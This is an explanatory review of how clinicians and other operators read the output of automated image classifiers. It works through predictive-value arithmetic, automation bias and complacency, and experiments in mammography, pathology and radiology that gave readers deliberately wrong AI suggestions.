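# How practitioners read automated image classifiers, and when they trust them too much

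## Image classifiers, the people who read their output, and what over-trust means

An image classifier is software that assigns an image, or a region of an image, to a category such as "cancer", "gun" or "same face". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on large collections of images that people have labeled. Hospitals run them on mammograms, tissue slides, retinal photographs and live video from the bowel. Airports run them on X-ray images of bags, police forces on photographs of suspects, and some schools on security camera feeds.

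In most of these settings, a trained person, the operator, receives the output and decides whether to recall a patient, open a bag or send officers to a door. Hospitals usually call an operator who interprets medical images a reader. Employers and regulators count on the operator to catch the software's mistakes.

Operators sometimes accept a classifier's wrong verdicts when they had the means to reject them, and they also reject correct ones. "Over-trust" is the everyday word for accepting too much. It covers both an attitude (trusting the software) and a behaviour (acting on its output), and automation researchers have spent some decades distinguishing between the two.

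### What the operator receives

The software gives each image a confidence score, often between 0 and 1, that rises with how strongly the image matches what the network learned to associate with a category. The score can be read as a probability only if the developer has checked the scores against known outcomes and adjusted them, and only for images from a population similar to the one used in that check. Otherwise, a score of 0.9 may not mean that nine in ten images with that score show cancer, though it is easy to read it that way.

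Products differ in how much they show users about this number. Some display a plain label, such as "refer" or "no finding". Others draw a box around the suspicious region, as detection software does during a colonoscopy or on a baggage X-ray. Facial recognition systems for police typically return a ranked list of candidate faces, each with a similarity score. Some medical products add a heatmap, a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of the image influenced the classifier. A further procedure generates the heatmap after the image has been classified. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, cautions that one widely used procedure of this type only approximates the original model and may misrepresent how it works.

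A classifier's output can also determine how images are ordered or assigned. Software may move high-scoring scans to the top of a radiologist's list, or send low-scoring mammograms to one reader instead of two. No label appears on the image, but a scan's place at the bottom of the list already gives the reader some indication of how the software scored it.

In a few uses, no reader checks the classifier's result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI support in diagnosis, describes a trial of 900 people with diabetes in which software screened for eye disease and no specialist checked the results at the point of care.

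The system raises an alert when an image's score exceeds a threshold. An image that scores 0.62 triggers an alert if the threshold is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7. A lower threshold catches more of what the operator is looking for but also produces more false alerts, so whoever sets it must decide which kind of error to tolerate. The manufacturer usually makes this decision, sometimes with the hospital or airport. An operator who sees only the alert cannot tell whether the score was just above the threshold or far above it.

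### A worked example

Sensitivity and specificity normally describe how well a classifier performs at a given threshold. Sensitivity is the share of images with the condition that the software flags. Specificity is the share of images without the condition that it labels normal. Calculating either requires a reference standard, which is an independent answer for each image, such as a biopsy result or the judgement of an expert panel.

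Suppose a screening programme collects 10,000 images, of which 60 show cancer, and runs software with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Cancer present | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 54 | 994 | 1,048 |
| Software calls the image normal | 6 | 8,946 | 8,952 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The software finds 54 of the 60 cancers. It also raises an alert on 10% of the 9,940 healthy images, producing 994 false positives. Only 54 of its 1,048 alerts are therefore right. This share, 5.2%, is the positive predictive value, and it matters more than the sensitivity or the specificity to the person looking at an alert. The negative predictive value is the share of "normal" verdicts that are right. Here it is 99.93%, or 8,946 of 8,952, and the other 6 are missed cancers.

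The general formula makes clear where the low figure comes from. With prevalence standing for the share of images that show the condition,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

When prevalence is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first. In the example the terms are 0.0054 and 0.0994.

The eye-disease system in Sánchez's review performed about this well, with a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. How likely an alert from such a system is to be right depends on how common the disease is among the patients examined. If the 90%/90% software is moved from the screening programme to a specialist clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 images show cancer, it raises 1,800 correct alerts and 800 false ones, so 69% of its alerts are right. Its "normal" results are much less safe than in the screening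 programme, because 200 of 7,400 miss a cancer. A reader who works in both places should therefore treat the software's output quite differently in each, even though the product and its published figures are the same.

Moving the threshold has limited benefit. Suppose a stricter setting in the screening programme raises specificity to 98% but lowers sensitivity to 75%. False alerts fall from 994 to about 199, but correct alerts also fall, to 45, and the software misses 15 cancers instead of 6. The positive predictive value rises to about 18%, which means that more than four in five alerts are still false.

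Researchers on warning systems described this problem long before hospitals used neural networks. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how operators respond to automated warnings of danger. They observed that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds tend to have a low positive predictive value, because the dangerous condition is so rare. Two years later, *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* applied the same reasoning to cars, where collisions are so uncommon that only a small proportion of even a good detector's alarms would precede one.

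### Why operators dismiss alerts and leave "normal" verdicts unchecked

In the example, about nineteen alerts in twenty are false. A reader who has worked through a few hundred of them has learned that the next one is probably false, and she will be right almost every time she dismisses one. Getty and colleagues noted that operators in this position often respond to a warning slowly or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of aviation warnings, cites earlier work by Sorkin and Woods in which a person and a detector together outperformed the person alone only when the false alarm rate was fairly low.

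Hildt discusses a possible case of people trusting a classifier too little, though this one worked on sound, not images. In Copenhagen, software analysed emergency calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classified a call as a cardiac arrest. It had higher sensitivity than the dispatchers and recognised arrests faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than dispatchers working alone. They seem to have neglected the alerts, and nobody has studied why. Hildt's possible explanations are poor training and communication when the tool was introduced, the lack of any explanation with the alerts, and a relatively high number of false alerts, each of which could send an ambulance to someone who did not need it.

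The "normal" verdicts teach the opposite lesson. A reader who rechecks all 8,952 of them with perfect skill will find six cancers, or one in about 1,500. At 50 images a day, she would on average check "normal" images for about six working weeks between one missed cancer and the next. The feedback is lopsided as well. A false alert comes to light on a second look or a further test, while a missed cancer may surface a year or two later in another clinic, if anyone connects it with the earlier image at all. (People searching for rare targets also miss more of them when no software is involved.)

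Clinical writing suggests the same, though the evidence is limited. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes clinicians who accept an automated system's guidance and stop looking for confirmation, an effect "reportedly strongest" when the system classifies a case as normal. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) cites a finding by Heudel and colleagues that excessive deference to software is strongest in ambiguous or low-prevalence cases, under time pressure, and where the interface makes acceptance the default.

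Neither habit is foolish. Leaving "normal" verdicts unchecked does harm only to the extent that the reader would have found some of the six cancers herself. If she misses ten of the sixty when working alone, she might do better relying on the software than ignoring it. The habit becomes dangerous when the error rate changes without her knowledge, for instance after a hospital buys a new scanner whose images differ from those in the training set. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes such a case, in which software that has usually been right keeps confidently predicting low cancer risk on an unfamiliar kind of input, and a busy clinician does not question the predictions.

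### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

The vocabulary for these habits comes from the study of cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) recounts two accidents typical of those that first drew researchers' attention. In one, pilots trusted the autopilot of their Airbus A320 and failed to take manual control as it flew the plane into a crash. In the other, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See contrast these crews with operators in paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

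In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley divided such cases into four categories. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, which can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. "Disuse" is neglecting or under-using it. They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, and that the people who set the trade-off between false alarms and omissions often fail to consider how rare the condition is. "Abuse" is automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They attributed abuse to designers and managers, and warned that it can promote both misuse and disuse among operators. A clinic that installed the software in the worked example and halved the time for each image could count as a case of abuse.

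Automation bias means giving an automated verdict more weight relative to other evidence than its reliability warrants. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, reproduces the formal definition that most authors repeat, in which Mosier and colleagues describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They divide the resulting errors into omission errors, where someone fails to notice a problem because the automation did not detect it, and commission errors, where someone wrongly follows the automation's recommendation. In the screening example, a reader makes an omission error if she passes one of the six missed cancers because no alert appeared, and a commission error if she recalls a healthy woman because of a false alert when the image gave her good reason not to.

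A medication error reported in PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* shows that an operator can commit the second kind of error even after noticing contrary evidence. A doctor had ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, a seizure drug, but the screen of the automated dispensing cabinet displayed 300 mg of long-acting diltiazem, which lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The nurse noticed that the screen and the medication record disagreed but assumed the screen was correct. By the next morning, the patient had dangerously low blood pressure and a slow pulse.

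*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed studies of software that supports clinical decisions. Most of the research found that the software improved performance overall, but the new errors it can introduce often went unrecognised. PSQH cites the review as finding that clinicians abandoned a correct decision of their own for wrong advice between 6% and 11% of the time. That figure pools quite different tasks and systems, few of them similar to a modern image classifier, so it gives an order of magnitude at best. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) also found both omission and commission errors among people using prescribing software, though correct alerts sharply reduced errors.

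### Complacency and attention

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after a long run of correct results. It differs in emphasis from automation bias, which concerns how much weight an operator gives the system's output rather than how hard she looks for herself. Either can lead a radiologist to miss a cancer, and someone who sees only the final report can't tell which was responsible.

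Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) that complacency and bias overlap because both depend on attention. An operator with several tasks at once is likely to take attention away from the one a machine appears to be handling well. On this account, complacency comes more from how people divide limited attention than from laziness. They reported it in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists similar conditions for clinicians, who are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when they are near the end of a shift.

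Attempts to identify complacent people in advance have been less successful. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a questionnaire to measure participants' general inclination to trust automation, then had them monitor an automated system of constant reliability. Those who scored as more prone to complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, and the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility for further research, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the system can do. The experiment gives little support for selecting operators who are sceptical by temperament.

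### Trust and its calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, here a piece of software, will help a person reach a goal in a situation where she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour. Trust guides it but does not determine it, because workload, time pressure, self-confidence and the effort of using the system also play a part. A radiologist with forty scans left may accept output she does not much trust, and a screener who thinks highly of the software may have no time to consult it.

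Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how capable the system is. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, which leads to misuse, and distrust as trust that falls short of them, which leads to disuse. They add two refinements that matter for image classifiers, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function of the system, or to its capability at a particular moment.

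In the worked example, the software gives the right verdict on 9,000 of 10,000 images, so a reader might well think of it as 90% accurate. That figure greatly overstates the reliability of its alerts, which are right 5.2% of the time, and somewhat understates the reliability of its "normal" verdicts, which are right 99.93% of the time. To be well calibrated, she needs at least two levels of trust in the same product, and probably more, since its accuracy may also vary with the type of lesion and the scanner.

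Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information on which a reader can base her trust: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works, and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether this use falls within their intent). She can find the purpose in the documentation, which may say, for example, that the developer trained the software only on adults. She can learn little about the process, because a neural network's output doesn't come with reasons she can check. She therefore relies mostly on performance, which she knows from published figures and from her own cases, though she seldom learns of missed cancers in those cases. Lee and See report that trust with only one basis can be volatile.

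### Four outcomes, and what an agreement rate cannot show

For a yes-or-no question, there are four possible outcomes, regardless of how the operator feels about the software. The software's answer is either right or wrong, and her final decision either matches that answer or does not.

| | Operator follows the verdict | Operator overrules the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict right | Correct decision | Under-reliance: the operator discards a correct answer |
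| Verdict wrong | Over-reliance: a commission error after a false alert, an omission error after a missed finding | Correct decision: the operator catches the error |

Hospitals and vendors can easily count how often operators agree with the software, because the computer logs both decisions. That count combines the two cells on the left, agreement with correct verdicts and agreement with wrong ones. Suppose three readers each review the 10,000 screening images, on which the software is right 9,000 times and wrong 1,000 times. Reader A overrules all the wrong verdicts and none of the correct ones. Reader B accepts every wrong verdict and overrules 1,000 correct "normal" verdicts. Reader C accepts every "normal" verdict and dismisses every alert.

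| | Agreement with software | Wrong verdicts followed | Right verdicts overruled | Cancers found | Healthy patients recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 90.0% | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Reader B | 90.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 54 | 1,994 |
| Reader C | 89.5% | 6 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

The three readers have almost identical agreement rates, but Reader A makes no mistakes, Reader B repeats all of the software's mistakes and adds her own, and Reader C finds no cancer.

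If the software is right on a share *a* of images, and the operator follows a share *r* of its right verdicts and *w* of its wrong ones, then agreement = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*. The log gives the agreement rate, but over-reliance is *w*, which can't be calculated from that rate while *a* and *r* are unknown. Knowing *a* can set a minimum for *w*. If an operator agreed with this software on 97% of 10,000 images, she must have followed at least 700 of its 1,000 wrong verdicts, since only 9,000 were right. But *a* comes from a reference standard, which the log does not contain.

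Even a full table with the truth filled in may not show whether the software influenced the operator, because "followed" may only mean "reached the same answer". If a tumour is too faint for the software to detect, the reader may miss it too, with or without the software's advice. Hildt reports that in the Copenhagen trial the dispatchers and the software missed the same patients, with the software missing fewer. To attribute an error to the software's influence, a researcher has to know what the operator would have decided without it. The researcher can record the operator's answer before showing her the verdict and see whether she changes it, or compare her with operators who never see the verdict.

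Asking operators how sure they feel is a poor way to measure over-trust. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a crossover study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. They were more confident with the system, even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose when the result did not justify it. The system conversed with users and did not mark up images, so the size of the effect may be different for image classifiers.

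Vaishya and Vaish (2026), in *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, propose that trainee surgeons record their own assessment before seeing the software's recommendation, then explain what the software added and where it might be wrong. Trainees would earn marks for their justification and none for merely agreeing with the software. Sánchez describes much the same sequence as "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the output as one piece of evidence and checks any disagreement. He presents it as one end of a continuum, not as a type of clinician he has observed, and its effect on patients is still conjecture.

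A researcher who wanted to study omission errors in the screening programme would have only six images out of 10,000 to work with, and would wait years for some of those cancers to come to light. For this practical reason, experimenters plant errors on purpose, as Dratsch and colleagues did when they gave radiologists incorrect suggestions on mammograms.

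## Experiments that gave radiologists and pathologists wrong answers

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from what they presented as a new AI system. The system was fake. The researchers controlled its suggestions and made 12 of them wrong.

For each mammogram, the sham system suggested a category from the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), and the radiologist then chose one. Category 1 means a normal mammogram and category 2 a clearly benign finding. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another examination after about six months. Category 4 is suspicious and category 5 highly suggestive of cancer, and both normally lead to a biopsy. The Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal, noted in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*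 (2023) that a category is not a diagnosis but helps doctors decide what to do next. Confusing categories 3 and 4 is therefore much more serious than confusing 1 and 2, because it can change whether a patient has a biopsy.

The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists grounds to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Number | Average experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
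|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The figures for years of experience come from a trade report, AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023). These figures probably cover all time in radiology, since Diagnostic Imaging, another trade publication, reports that the inexperienced group had been reading mammograms for an average of only five months.

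On the 12 images with wrong suggestions, inexperienced radiologists averaged between two and three correct ratings, and very experienced ones averaged five or six. The inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely than the other two groups to follow a suggestion that was too high, and were less confident in their own ratings. Readers worked faster as the experiment went on, possibly because they had practiced the task, had come to trust the suggestions more, or both.

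### How much of the fall the wrong advice caused

Sánchez considers this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias in diagnosis, but lists several reasons not to apply the percentages to a working clinic. The suggestions were invented, their error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. It is hard to predict whether these differences exaggerate or understate the bias. Readers may check less carefully when nothing is at stake, but frequent errors also give an alert reader many chances to notice a problem with the system.

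The comparison also lacks unaided readings. All 27 radiologists saw a suggestion on every image, so the gap between 79.7% and 19.8% combines the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated half of these mammograms correctly on their own, correct suggestions added about 30 percentage points and wrong ones removed about 30. If they would have rated 70% correctly, wrong suggestions would account for about 50 of the 60 points.

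Readers often disagree about the exact category even without advice. Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, had ten Romanian radiology residents rate 223 breasts unaided. The residents chose the same category as two expert radiologists in 46.6% of readings and came within one category in 88.6%. They had at most a year's experience in breast imaging and rated different images, so their results can't replace the missing baseline, but they do suggest that some of the 79.7% came from the correct suggestions.

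In an eye-tracking experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the software missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the software. Missing a cancer that the software failed to flag is an omission error. The readers' eye movements changed only when the prompts were incorrect. The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong, so the 39%, like Dratsch's figures, is not a forecast for ordinary screening.

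*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) had found a similar problem in dermatology a few years earlier. It tested some 300 readers from 41 countries on images of pigmented skin lesions. Good AI support made readers more accurate, especially the least experienced, but faulty support misled readers at every level of experience, including experts.

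### Estimating tumour cells with and without software

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a working classifier's own mistakes instead of inventing wrong answers. They recorded each expert's opinion before the software had any part in the decision.

Twenty-eight participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the tumour cell percentage of tissue samples, which is the share of all the cells in an image that belong to the tumour. It is difficult to judge by eye because it depends on the number of cells, not the area they cover, and cell types differ greatly in size. Laboratories need the figure because a genetic test on a sample with too little tumour DNA can give a false negative.

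Each participant first estimated the percentage on 20 images without the software. Two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with the software's prediction on screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran for half of the images. The researchers had trained the software on one collection of breast cancer images, then used it on images from that collection and two others. It was highly accurate on about half of the 20 images and made substantial errors on the rest.

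Overall, the software reduced the average distance between an estimate and the reference standard, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate of tumour content as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference standard. That threshold is the minimum tumour content for direct DNA sequencing. The 28 experts gave 560 estimates with the software, and in 67 of these an expert switched to the software's side of the threshold. Twenty-nine switches corrected an earlier mistake, and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The researchers counted those 38 as automation bias, a rate of about 7% of all estimates made with the software.

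The software brought estimates closer to the truth on average, but the switches across the threshold did more harm than good. The switches would matter more to a laboratory that mainly needs to know whether a sample qualifies for sequencing.

Experts abandoned a correct answer equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 estimates each. The resulting errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points from the reference standard compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues report this difference without testing it statistically, because there were so few cases and both groups varied widely. They also acknowledge that a ten-second timer poorly imitates a pathologist's working day, where the pressure comes from the number of cases still waiting.

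### Measuring how far people move towards advice

A threshold count ignores most of what happens when someone estimates a number. Researchers who study advice often use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

Suppose a pathologist first estimates 30%, the software estimates 50%, and her final answer is 40%. She moved 10 of the 20 points toward the software's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully. If she moves away from the software's estimate and answers 20%, the weight is −0.5. The weight is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate.

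Rosbach and colleagues mainly used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the distance between the first and final estimates by the sum of that distance and the distance from the final estimate to the advice. The pathologist who moves from 30% to 40% again scores 0.5. But the one who moves away to 20% scores 10 ÷ (10 + 30), or 0.25, as if she had mildly accepted the advice she rejected. The average score was 0.51 across the experiment, 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, and the difference between the two conditions was statistically significant.

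They interpret this pull as anchoring, the tendency of a number someone has seen to draw later judgements towards it, even when the number is irrelevant. But a weight of 0.5 is not in itself a mistake. Someone who receives an independent estimate about as good as her own should normally move about halfway towards it. With that weight, the pathologist in the example goes from 10 points off to exactly right if the true percentage is 40%, but from 5 points off to 15 if it is 25%.

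The experts could partly tell good predictions from bad ones and gave the good ones more weight, but the bad ones still influenced them. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model of the expert's final estimate, using her first estimate and the software's prediction as inputs. When the software's prediction was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, its coefficient was 0.74 and hers was 0.26. When the prediction was further from the truth, its coefficient fell to 0.30 and hers rose to 0.64.

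Some of this movement would probably have happened without any software, because pathologists are known to vary in how they estimate tumour cells. One who writes 24% today may write 27% in two weeks, which crosses the threshold. Rosbach and colleagues ran no second round without software, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the 38 reversals. This inconsistency also inflates the 0-to-1 measure. A pathologist who goes from 30% to 34% scores 0.2 when the software's estimate is 50%, even without having looked at it. The 0.74 has a related weakness, since a better second look brings an expert closer to the truth, and therefore closer to any software that is also near it.

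Experts with longer careers relied on the software somewhat less, as did those who had felt confident when working alone. Those who felt more confident in the second round relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale once the experts had the software.

### Why the two headline rates differ

Inexperienced radiologists were wrong on about 80% of the images with a wrong suggestion. Pathology experts abandoned a correct answer in about 7% of their assisted estimates. These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that pathologists resist bad advice better than radiologists.

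For example, a reader might make 100 judgements with software that is wrong on 20 of them. Working alone, she would have been right on 15 of those 20. With the software, she gives up six of those 15 correct answers and still gets wrong the five she would have missed alone. Rosbach's method divides the six by all 100 judgements, which gives 6%. Dratsch's method uses only the 20 images with wrong advice, and she is right on nine of them (45%) and wrong on 11 (55%). A researcher who wanted to know how often wrong advice makes her give up a correct answer would divide six by 15 and report 40%.

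The two experiments also differed in what counted as a correct answer. Radiologists had to choose the exact BI-RADS category, while pathologists only had to give an estimate on the correct side of 25%. If wrong advice moved a pathologist's estimate from 60% to 90% on a sample whose true figure was 60%, her answer still counted as correct.

Rosbach and colleagues note that their 7% lies within the range of 6% to 11% in the review by Goddard and colleagues, and see this as a sign that automation bias is fairly stable across medical specialties. This is weak evidence, because a rate calculated over all judgements depends on how often the software is wrong. If the same experts behaved the same way with software that made half as many errors, the 7% would roughly halve.

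In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) count errors the software may have caused separately from errors the pathologist would probably have made anyway. Eight French pathologists each examined 115 slides of larynx tissue with and without a classifier, at least two weeks apart and in random order. The classifier sorted the slides into normal tissue, low-grade or high-grade precancerous change, and invasive cancer. Cancer slides accounted for 312 of the 920 assisted readings.

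With the classifier, the pathologists missed cancer in 35 of those 312 readings. In 19 of the 35, the classifier had missed it too. In just five of those 19, the same pathologist had recognised the cancer when working alone. In the other 14, the pathologist missed it both times.

Those five readings are 1.6% of the total, and each was a cancer that a pathologist had correctly diagnosed without help. But average sensitivity for cancer rose from 82.7% to 88.8% with the classifier, or about 19 fewer readings that missed a cancer across the panel. The software's mistakes were concentrated on six slides with unusual features, such as crushed tissue or cancer growing under a normal surface. The classifier had given all six low confidence scores, which the less experienced pathologists did not take into account.

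The classifier made the opposite mistake on three slides, calling a precancerous change cancer. The pathologists corrected all three.

### The same wrong advice from a colleague

Doctors can also follow wrong advice when they think it came from another doctor. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave physicians chest X-rays with written diagnostic advice, some of it wrong. They told some participants that the advice came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist, though people had written all of it. Wrong advice reduced accuracy under either label, even among radiologists, who rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it.

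Sánchez takes this as a sign that over-reliance reflects how clinicians use any advice when they are uncertain, not just advice from machines. If so, "automation bias" may be a misleading name for part of what the experiments measure, since a radiologist who accepts a wrong BI-RADS category from software might also have accepted it from a senior colleague.

Some comparisons suggest that people give more weight to advice from software than to advice from other people. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved on average about 30% of the way towards outside advice. They contrast this with about 50% in their own study and 54% in a study of general practitioners who saw an algorithm's estimate of cancer risk. But the tasks and advisers differed between studies, and the advice may have deserved different weights. Gaube and colleagues held the advice constant and changed only its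 label, so their result is better evidence of whether the label matters.

The way errors spread does seem particular to software, because a classifier repeats the same mistake for everyone who opens the image, whereas colleagues tend to make different mistakes. In the larynx experiment, the pathologists' average agreement with each other rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when they used the classifier, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hospitals usually welcome this consistency, but it is a drawback where a second reader is supposed to catch what the first one missed, because two readers who have both seen the same wrong answer are less independent than they appear.

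Software also produces a result for every image, whereas a doctor usually asks a colleague only about difficult cases and gets an explicit answer. An image the classifier leaves unmarked has in effect been given a negative result, and the ten screening readers in the eye-tracking experiment found fewer cancers when the classifier marked nothing.

### Deciding first and other remedies

Making readers commit to an answer before they see a number or category on the screen might keep it from swaying them. Vaishya and Vaish recommend this for trainee surgeons. *Who goes first?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities on X-rays. Some saw the AI's findings from the start, and others had to record a provisional answer first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less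 likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

Deciding before seeing the software's answer therefore seems to reduce reliance in general, without making readers much better at choosing when to rely on it. This helps when the software is poor, but if the software is usually right where the reader is wrong, she may defend her own mistakes. In both cases, the procedure records her unaided answer.

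Four weeks after the Romanian residents had read the images unaided, Cîrlig and colleagues gave them the same images again, with their earlier ratings and the output of a commercial AI product. The residents changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings, or 9.7%. Of these changes, 131 brought them closer to the experts' category and 80 took them further away. The changes were mostly in the direction the software indicated. Where it reported high suspicion, the residents raised 63 ratings and lowered three.

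The residents' confidence shifted more readily than their ratings. It rose in 372 readings and fell in 57. In 325 readings they changed only their confidence, and in 271 of those they said this was because they trusted the AI over their initial judgement. A resident who keeps the same category but feels surer of it may be less inclined to ask for help, even though she has not made a new error.

Every resident decided before seeing the software's answer, so the study did not test the effect of deciding first. No resident took a second look without the software, which might have produced some of the same corrections.

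In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists, and if so, what can we do about it?*, Bernstein and colleagues (2023) had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first time, the radiologists had no AI. The other three times, they saw sham AI results, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Before one of these sessions, the researchers told them that the AI's results would be kept on file, and before another, that the results would be deleted.

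Wrong AI results led to more errors under both conditions. The false positive rate was 51.4% without AI, 86.0% when the radiologists expected the result to stay on file, and 80.5% when they expected it to be deleted. The false negative rate rose from 2.7% to 33.0% and 26.7%, respectively. Radiologists may hesitate to contradict a result that somebody could later find in the patient's record, for example if the patient sues. But expecting deletion prevented only a small part of the increase in errors, and six readers with 12 wrong results provide little evidence for a policy. A hospital that deleted the results also could not find out later when its software had misled someone.

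No study has fairly tested whether training protects against wrong advice, either. Sánchez reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Half received a language model's unaltered advice on written cases, and half received advice into which the researchers had inserted serious errors. The errors made the physicians' reasoning less accurate despite the course. The trial included no physicians who hadn't taken the course, and they might have done even worse.

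Other proposals have less evidence behind them. In comments that RSNA published, Dratsch suggested showing readers how confident the system is, teaching them how it reaches its results, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Showing confidence may not be enough, because less experienced pathologists in the larynx experiment followed wrong verdicts even with the confidence scores on the screen. In an editorial that AuntMinnie summarises, Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna recommended giving each radiologist regular feedback on their performance and using AI to sort cases in the background.

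### When the reference standard changes

Every rate in these experiments depends on what someone decided was the right answer. Cîrlig and colleagues used the agreed opinion of two experts, as did the larynx experiment, and Rosbach and colleagues used cell labels from public image collections. In the preprint *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) scored the same set of answers against two reference standards to test how much depends on that decision.

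Fifty-one Hungarian school pupils aged 15 to 18, with no medical training, looked for osteoarthritis on 50 knee X-rays, once alone and once with a classifier, 28 days apart and in random order. With the classifier, they recorded their own diagnosis, saw the classifier's answer, then gave a final diagnosis. The X-rays came with labels from a public collection, and the researchers had trained the classifier on other labels from the same source. They selected the 50 images so that the classifier's answers matched the labels on 35 of them.

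Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren-Lawrence scale, where 1 means doubtful. The researchers counted grade 0 as healthy and grades 2 to 4 as osteoarthritis. Of the 50 X-rays, 25 were labelled grade 0 in the collection and 25 were labelled grade 2 or above. A panel of one radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images without seeing the labels, and met to settle their disagreements. They judged 23 images doubtful, which left 27 clear ones, 21 with osteoarthritis and six without. Five of the 21 had been labelled healthy in the collection.

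| | Collection's labels, 50 images | Panel's grades, 27 clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' accuracy alone | 60.4% | 78.4% |
| Pupils' accuracy with the classifier | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Pupil agreed with a wrong verdict, as a share of all decisions | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Pupil agreed with a wrong verdict, as a share of the classifier's wrong verdicts | 52% | 35% |

By the collection's labels, the classifier produced a clear and statistically significant improvement. By the panel's grades, the improvement was about half as large, and in the main analysis it could have been due to chance. (The higher accuracy in the right-hand column means little, as a pupil who answered "osteoarthritis" every time would have scored 77.8%.)

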